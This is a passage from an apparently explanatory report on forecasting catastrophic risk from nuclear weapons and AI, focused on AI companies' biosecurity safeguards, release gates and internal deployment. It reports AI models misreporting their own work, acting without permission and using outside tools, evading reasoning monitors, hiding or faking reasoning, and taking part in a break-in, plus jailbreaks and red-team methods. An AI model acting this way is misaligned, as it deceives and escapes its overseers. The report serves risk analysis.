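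With a range that wide, the method of averaging matters as much as the forecasts. The plain average of the highest and lowest London estimates is about 1 in 10,000. Their geometric mean, the kind of average that the Good Judgment Project's formula is based on, is 1 in 10 million. A plain average makes sense for someone who thinks each forecaster might be right, but one careless high answer can dominate it. The geometric mean can be dragged down by one absurdly low answer.

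None of these forecasters could see what governments were doing in private to prevent a war. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* criticizes such estimates in general for this gap, and adds that repeated public threats tend to raise the estimates even when nothing has changed. Hidden safeguards at an AI company could likewise make the true risk lower than outsiders think.

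### Experts and superforecasters on nuclear catastrophe

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran a larger survey that asked for one probability instead of a chain. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

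The experts' 5% over about 20 years is roughly 0.25% a year. The fault-tree estimate of accidental war between the United States and Russia is much higher, with a mean of 2% a year, or about a one-in-three chance over 20 years. This is surprising because the fault tree left out most routes to war, so its estimate should be the lower one. The experts seem to think that leaders are much less likely to act on a false alarm than the fault tree assumed.

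The survey also covered safeguards, including a proposal for every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for ways a weapon might be used by accident or mistake, and to plan fixes. The median expert thought these fail-safe reviews would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 10%. A 20% cut would lower a 5% estimate to 4%. That one-point change is much smaller than the four-point gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk, so the choice of which group to trust affects the estimate more than the reviews would.

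The experts gave the reviews only a 15% chance of going ahead, and the superforecasters gave them 7%. None of these answers measures how good the existing fail-safes are, because an expert might expect a review to achieve little either because the systems are already safe or because governments would ignore its findings.

### The June 2026 panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey, closed on 10 June, about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts made conditional forecasts, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it equals or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

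| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

A reader who thinks the two cases equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would put the risk by 2030 at about 0.54%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the rapid case. The experts answered before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so they could not have considered that failure.

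The threshold of 10% of humanity is very high. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another survey from 2026, reports that its 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from each of 18 types of AI risk. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The two panels may disagree about the risk, but they must also have meant different things by a catastrophe.

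The institute's summary of the forecasters' reasoning contains little about what AI companies do, and it does not report what anyone assumed about access controls, monitoring or internal deployment. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The question closest to a deployment gate was whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median answer was 50%, and some of those who expected a later restriction thought the companies' own restraint would replace government action.

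### Twenty per cent against 0.12%

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to look more closely at why people disagree (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The concerned group began with a median of 25% and the sceptics with 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

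The disagreement persisted despite a serious effort to resolve it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The gap does not measure how divided experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder suggested many of the concerned experts.

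Both groups were about 90% confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

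Safeguards are clearly part of the disagreement about society's response, and perhaps part of the disagreement about dangerous goals, since training is meant to prevent such goals. But society's response also includes laws, treaties and shutting systems down after a disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues do not say how much of the gap any of these accounts for, and readers cannot work it out from the medians.

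The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether an outside evaluator such as METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of such abilities more than theoretical arguments. Yet the answer to one of the strongest questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average. These questions were mostly about what AI can do, and much less about whether anyone's safeguards work.

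Two forecasters can give the same overall risk estimate but disagree about how much safeguards matter, and a survey that collects only the overall estimates would miss the disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that a company's safeguards work, and puts the risk at 0.1% if they do and 9.1% if they don't, for an overall risk of 1%. Another thinks the safeguards make no difference and puts the risk at 1% either way. If both learn that the safeguards have been off all year, the first should raise their estimate to 9.1% and the second should stay at 1%.

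Conditional forecasts can show how much an unknown fact would change the estimated risk. Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3%. It rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1% if it does not. If a single forecaster gave those three numbers, they would also imply a 9% chance of deployment. A panel on AI risk could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without a monitor that covers every internal run, and then estimate how likely it is that the monitor exists. A study of AI-assisted bioweapons asked its forecasters about particular safeguards, and outsiders can test some of the safeguards against that kind of misuse themselves.

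## Biological misuse and the safeguards on AI models

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Participants estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then said how their estimates would change if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) gained certain abilities, and if two safeguards were in force.

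| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in force | 0.4% |

Under the first safeguard, developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models closed and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) Under the second, major economies would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% figure assumes both safeguards are in place, so it is not an estimate of what a company's filters achieve alone.

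### A test that AI passed early

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

Taken literally, this result would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, but later forecasters did not go that far. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe another of the institute's surveys, which began some months after the o3 result. Its 77 respondents again gave a median of 0.3%, even though the event now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. (It also included laboratory accidents, which no control on a chatbot would prevent.)

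Some respondents may not have heard about o3. But people who imagine AI passing a hard test in the 2030s probably imagine it being better at other things too, so an early pass means less than they assumed. A forecaster should be wary of adopting an old conditional forecast just because its condition has come true.

AI models have since scored well above experts on tests of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for the models it compared on a similar test about human pathogens. The median expert scored below 31%, even though the questions were chosen to suit each expert's field.

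### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Answering questions about virology is different from doing the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

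Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much AI helps a novice and did not test the safeguards.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%) and generally got further through each procedure. But the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

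Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. The median respondent in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would succeed. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They seem to think that novices' laboratory skills explain only part of the risk.

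The trial is good evidence that few novices could have made a serious attempt with the AI of mid-2025. Novices would also have needed a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied. The trial is weaker evidence about 2026, because the models have improved, and it did not cover trained biologists. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, biology experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with catastrophic scenarios at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time.

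Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Case studies like these prove that people attempt it, but the first term in the risk formula requires a yearly count of attempts, and Anthropic can count only the ones it notices.

### Blending two conditional forecasts

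The forecasts about safeguards assume a much more helpful AI than the one in the trial. Suppose that such an AI exists, and that an outside forecaster cannot tell whether the two safeguards are in force. The forecaster can weight each conditional forecast by the chance that its condition holds:

*risk = p × 0.4% + (1 − p) × 1.25%*

Here *p* is the chance that both safeguards are in force. If *p* is 70%, the risk is 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.25% = 0.655%, or about one chance in 150 that year. More than half of that risk comes from the 30% chance that the safeguards are not both in force.

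Each drop of ten percentage points in *p* adds 0.085 percentage points to the risk. Proof that both safeguards were in force would lower the estimate to 0.4%, and proof that they were not would nearly double it, to 1.25%. Secrecy about the safeguards can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about three at most. Forecasters disagree far more about the risk itself. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

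The calculation takes two shortcuts. It blends group medians, although it would be better to blend each expert's own two forecasts and then take the median. It also treats 1.25% as the risk without safeguards, when the experts had only to assume that AI had the ability. If they thought there was a 20% chance of having both safeguards anyway, their implied risk without them is about 1.46%, and the blend rises to 0.72%. (A full estimate must also allow for the chance that AI lacks the ability, and a later section blends more than two possibilities.)

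The 70% figure needs more support than the arithmetic. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the safeguards on models but only 50% sure of compulsory DNA screening should set *p* at 45% if the two are independent, which gives a risk of 0.87%. Outsiders can check whether a country's law requires DNA screening, but not whether a company's filter is running.

### How companies control access

Anthropic's two 2026 models are the same system with different controls. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks high-risk work in biology. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of the blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. This lets a vaccine researcher work without giving everyone the same access, but it depends on how good the vetting is.

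Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter, itself a smaller AI system, that redirects biology requests it flags as risky from Fable 5 to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, which frustrated ordinary users. In August 2026 it retrained the filter and cut these diversions by about 85%, though virology and toxicology requests still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter has become easier to defeat.

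Companies can also ban accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests. Bans work better when users have to prove who they are, because a banned person then has trouble opening another account. A company also has to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, because its filters and bans do not apply to a copy on somebody else's computers.

### Four companies' claims, and eleven months without a filter

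In summer 2025, four leading companies began to say that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI did so as a precaution, and its *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" of the danger. From then on, the companies' case for safety depended on their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares what the companies had published by that August. Stein-Perlman runs a website that grades AI companies on safety, and these are his judgements.

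| Company | Controls on use | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan, decent evidence that the filters are robust | Adequate if its claims are true, but they exclude many insiders |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan, decent evidence | Does not say which attackers it can stop |
| Google DeepMind | Uses filters but discloses almost nothing about them | Believable claim to a level he considers too low |
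| xAI | Says it has filters, not how good they are | "Very implausible" claim to stop criminals |

Even where the controls looked good enough, Stein-Perlman thought it was unclear whether companies always ran them. Anthropic, which he rated highest, was not running its biological filters on one large group of users at the time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a lapse that Anthropic disclosed a year after it began. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so the company's normal reviews could not find the problem.

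Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist.

Fifty thousand people is a small share of Anthropic's users, but a small unfiltered group can get more dangerous answers than all the filtered users combined. In the invented example from the missile comparison, ten million users got ten dangerous answers past a filter. If, as in that example, one user in 100,000 asks 100 times for help with mass murder, 50,000 unfiltered users would get fifty on average. Anthropic's clean review is consistent with this estimate, since under the same assumptions there is a 61% chance that none of the 50,000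 had such plans.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company has since changed its rating for that period to "low". Its September system card rates the risk for Mythos 5.1 as "low, but still not negligible". The safeguards it lists are filters, vetted exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks and protection of the weights.

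OpenAI's recent *Path to Astra* covers hacking in more detail than biology. It describes layers of trained refusals, filters, later review of suspicious use, and action against offenders, and says the company has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February. This is some evidence of OpenAI's general competence, but its filter for biology requests could be poor even if its filter for hacking requests is good. Stein-Perlman's verdicts on Google DeepMind and xAI are now more than a year old, and either company may have improved since.

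Independent testing gives better support for a high *p*. American and British government institutes have continuing access to Anthropic's systems, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Such testers can show that a filter is hard to defeat. They would have found the contractor gap only if they had also known that the contractors' platforms existed and checked them.

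In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August disclosures, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found them mildly reassuring overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His reaction makes sense for someone who already assumed there were gaps. Anyone who assumed the filters ran everywhere should lower *p*, and should probably lower it for the other companies too, since they have published nothing comparable about their own failures.

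How far to lower *p* depends on what "in force" means. Anthropic met the standard for at most three of the fourteen months to mid-July 2026 if the filters must cover every route to the model, but may have met it throughout if they need only cover ordinary public use. The experts probably meant something like the second, but they were also thinking of frontier models in general. If each of the four companies independently has a 90% chance of adequate controls, the chance that all four do is 66%. Combined with a 60% chance of compulsory DNA screening, this lowers *p* to 39% and raises the risk to about 0.9%. That risk estimate is somewhat too high, because three well-protected companies out of four are better than none, but a *p* of 70% still looks hard to defend.

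### What a safety case must show

A company that wanted outsiders to believe in a high *p* could publish a safety case. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a stated threshold. Three claims support it:

1. The only way the assistant could raise this risk is by helping novices along one specified route to harm.
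2. If the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its procedures, that help will not push the risk over the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

Most of the paper's method concerns the second claim. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, whose members are paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans. It then estimates the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with the safeguards on. The last estimate minus the first is the risk that the assistant adds.

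An imperfect filter can still be worth having, because the delay it causes makes some people give up. Suppose that 100 people a year would start a project that takes two months with an unprotected assistant, and that 50 of them would persist that long. If safeguards add four months and only ten people would persist for six, the number who finish falls by 80%. A company that reports only the share of requests blocked therefore leaves out most of what a forecaster needs.

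For the result to be reliable, the red team must be at least as skilled, well resourced and motivated as the novices it represents. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than those the public will face, and the model must behave the same way in the test as it does after release. The developer must also keep testing after release, because new jailbreaks appear, and be able to fix a problem before the risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an example.

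In the paper's outline, eleven smaller claims support the second main claim and none support the third, but the third claim failed at Anthropic. The company could have had excellent red-team results for its filters and still have failed to apply them to 50,000 people. A convincing case would need to list every route to the model and include a log of when the safeguards were on for each route.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* is a real document of roughly this kind. It argues that Anthropic's safeguards meet the company's own standard, and the public version omits company secrets, details that could help attackers and unfinished analysis. Anthropic published it in May 2025, the month the contractor gap began. The full text might not have helped an outsider much, because in February 2026 the company still did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

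### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off its safeguards. Stein-Perlman concludes that other companies' controls need only stop their models from adding to what open, stolen or poorly protected models already offer. If an open model could give the same help, even perfect controls at Anthropic would barely change the world's risk.

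Anthropic's risk reports give two assessments. The marginal risk is what the company's models add to the risk from other developers' models. The absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A careless company could truthfully report a tiny marginal risk if its rivals were careless too. Someone estimating the chance of an epidemic needs to know about the whole industry, including the developers that publish no risk reports.

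Open models also undermine the 0.4% forecast, which assumed that frontier models had to be closed. The danger depends on what a model can do. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and so arguably not at the frontier, but an open model that reaches the dangerous level six months late will be just as dangerous.

Controls on closed models can still delay the increase in risk. Suppose that at the start of January closed models become able to help half of non-experts make influenza virus, and that an open model matches them in July. Even with flawless controls on every closed model and compulsory DNA screening, the conditions behind the 0.4% would hold for only half the year. The risk for that year would be 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.25% = 0.825%, or somewhat less because the DNA screening would continue. The following year, the screening would have to provide most of the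 protection.

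## Releases that were stopped, and who could stop them

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer cancelling a release for safety reasons.

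### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

The second fault may be a side effect of an improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when it is blocked finishes more work, but it is also more likely to get around a restriction.

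The press disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model, while Zeff wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said when, or whether, the model could meet its requirements.

Outsiders also don't know how strict the standard was. Jain described the kinds of test on which the model did badly, but OpenAI gave neither the model's scores nor the scores it needed. The company's published thresholds are little help because they cover dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on honesty and on staying within its instructions, for which outsiders have no comparable threshold. Reaching a published threshold also doesn't always prevent release.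 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections even though it had reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

A rejected model may also leave less public evidence than an approved one, because it may never get a system card.

The next Astra model makes the standard even harder to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may be much milder, which could justify treating the two cases differently, but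 nobody outside OpenAI can check without the rejected model's scores.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain announced the result, but OpenAI has not said whether its Safety Advisory Group recommended the refusal or whether the company's leaders accepted it readily. This matters because a process that needs the chief executive's agreement to stop a release is a weaker safeguard than one that can stop it over his objection.

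OpenAI stood to gain from looking careful. Beaumont pointed out that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. There is no evidence that either fact affected the decision.

The public does not know whether OpenAI's staff went on using GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. But staff probably had the model already, because it was only days or weeks from release and employees had used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its launch, according to OpenAI's launch announcement for that model. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI deactivated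 an unreleased model that had played a key part in it, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What one refusal tells a forecaster

The decision shows that OpenAI's review process can stop a release. Outsiders can't work out from it how often the process fails, because they don't know how many models OpenAI has approved that a careful reviewer with all the facts would have stopped.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a release gate is equally likely to be strict, lax or a sham. A strict gate stops 80% of doubtful models, a lax one stops 20%, and a sham stops none. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster should expect 67% of doubtful models to get through. One refusal rules out a sham, but how much it changes the estimate depends on how many doubtful models came up for approval.

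| Doubtful models considered | Refused | Chance that the gate is strict | Doubtful models expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 80% |

If GPT-6.1 Astra was the only doubtful model, the refusal should cut the estimated failure rate by half. If two other doubtful models were released, the estimate should stay the same, and if nine were, it should rise. These figures are invented, but forecasters do face the problem of not knowing how many doubtful models were released. OpenAI could largely solve it by publishing how many models its staff put forward each year, how many it sent back, and how many it approved over a reviewer's objection.

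The number of refusals may also be too low. OpenAI confirmed this case only after the Journal's report, and it could have dropped other models before anyone outside the company had heard of them. Counting any such refusals would make the gate look more effective.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by refusing, since it had released a strong model that month and had a better one ready by mid-November. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model on which a year's revenue depended.

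A forecaster can learn more about internal risk from OpenAI's slowdown in August, because its measures applied to work inside the company, which cancelling a public release does not necessarily affect. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, gave the Hugging Face break-in as a second reason for caution and set out plans to secure the company's research systems and monitor more of its models' written reasoning.

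### Vetoes held by a company, a government and a trust

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first of its Mythos models only to organisations it had chosen, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Outsiders could easily see this limit because they could not get the model. But Anthropic had set the limit itself and could relax it without anyone's permission. By September it was offering everyone Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.1.

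OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, offering it at first only to businesses so that they had time to repair their systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two releases and adds that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the same day. A customer's ban protects at most that customer and doesn't change anyone else's access.

On 12 June 2026, the US government overruled a company's choice of customers by issuing a directive that suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. Customers abroad could see the effect, but the government need not reveal its evidence for such an order, and it can lift the order without showing that the danger has passed.

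Two weeks later the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Because this was a request, its force depended on how much OpenAI feared the consequences of refusing. It also covered only customers, and even a perfect government check on every customer would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July. A version of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in that break-in during one of OpenAI's own tests.

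Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a slower kind of power over releases. The company's filing of 26 October 2026, made before it sold shares to the public, gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less to gain personally from a profitable release than most directors would. The right to elect directors doesn't let trustees block a release themselves, so if they disagreed with one they would have to work through the board, and they would be too late if that took a month and the release was a week away.

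Outsiders will be able to see whom the trust appoints, but probably not what the trustees argued about or which releases they questioned. The trust's power has no end date, though the filing allows for amendments. On almost everything outside that power, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. A forecaster should assume that the trust makes a reckless board somewhat less likely over several years, but has almost no effect on whether a particular model is released next week.

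### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the same revision, it promised to tell the public more, including through the risk reports described earlier.

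Anthropic's argument is serious because pausing alone could increase the total risk. Suppose that Anthropic and three equally capable rivals each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. A pause by Anthropic alone would cut the total from 0.4% to 0.3%. But if its customers moved to the rivals, and the extra money and use raised each rival's contribution by half, the total would rise to 0.45%. Nobody knows whether the effect on rivals would be nearly that large, and a public pause might also encourage others to follow.

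Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show that the criticism was widespread, but they aren't evidence of how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

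The critics are right that outsiders lost a commitment they could check. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had kept training a model after admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, everyone could have seen that it had broken its word. Its spokesperson now says that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which doesn't commit the company to doing so. The company says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. But in August, just before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

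OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A forecaster looking several years ahead therefore has to estimate both whether a promise will still be in force and whether the company will keep it. If a company has a 30% chance each year of withdrawing a promise, the promise has a 49% chance of lasting two years, so it will more likely than not be gone by then, however reliably the company keeps the promises still in force.

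### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

A board with clear legal power may still lack the facts it needs to use that power. In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then lost their seats.

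Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked. The journalist Keach Hagey later described an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

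OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded to the interview by saying he was disappointed that Toner had returned to the matter. He pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that worries about product safety, security or the pace of development were not the reason for the dismissal.

The reply does not fully answer the charge, because directors could have received wrong information about safety and still have dismissed Altman for a broader loss of trust. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see what the lawyers found about the safety processes. Toner was a party to the dispute, which makes her general statement somewhat weaker evidence. The story about the three approvals is stronger evidence because someone with the panel's records could disprove it.

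McNamara likewise believed in nuclear launch locks that gave little protection. A board's veto stops a dangerous release only if the directors learn of the problem, decide to act, and can enforce their decision. If each step has a 50% chance of success, given that the previous ones succeeded, the veto works one time in eight. The last step failed at OpenAI in 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days. OpenAI has since changed its directors and its structure, so that failure is only weak evidence about its board today.

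### When the strongest models stay inside

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies should release another frontier model at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

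Mills's sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people watching. Staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first.

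Employees who work with a model can know how it behaved in a test, but they can only guess what executives will do next year, so their claims about tests deserve more trust. Mills has more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for an article, but does not say how many of them had independent knowledge. The number also doesn't show what share of the staff agrees.

Public evidence supports some of what they said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so the gap between internal and public models is real. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company did release, was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The claim that some models may be impossible to contain has less public support.

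In their replies, the companies disputed little of this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and accepted that the company's responsibility begins in training.

Keeping a model internal removes most of the risk of misuse by outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would create a yearly risk of 0.4% from misuse and 0.2% from loss of control. If the company used it only internally, the risk from misuse might fall to 0.02%, which would reduce the total from 0.6% to 0.22%. More than 90% of the remaining risk would then come from loss of control. That share could also grow, because a company that can't sell its best model has more reason to use it for its own research, where the model would have access to the company's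 code and computers.

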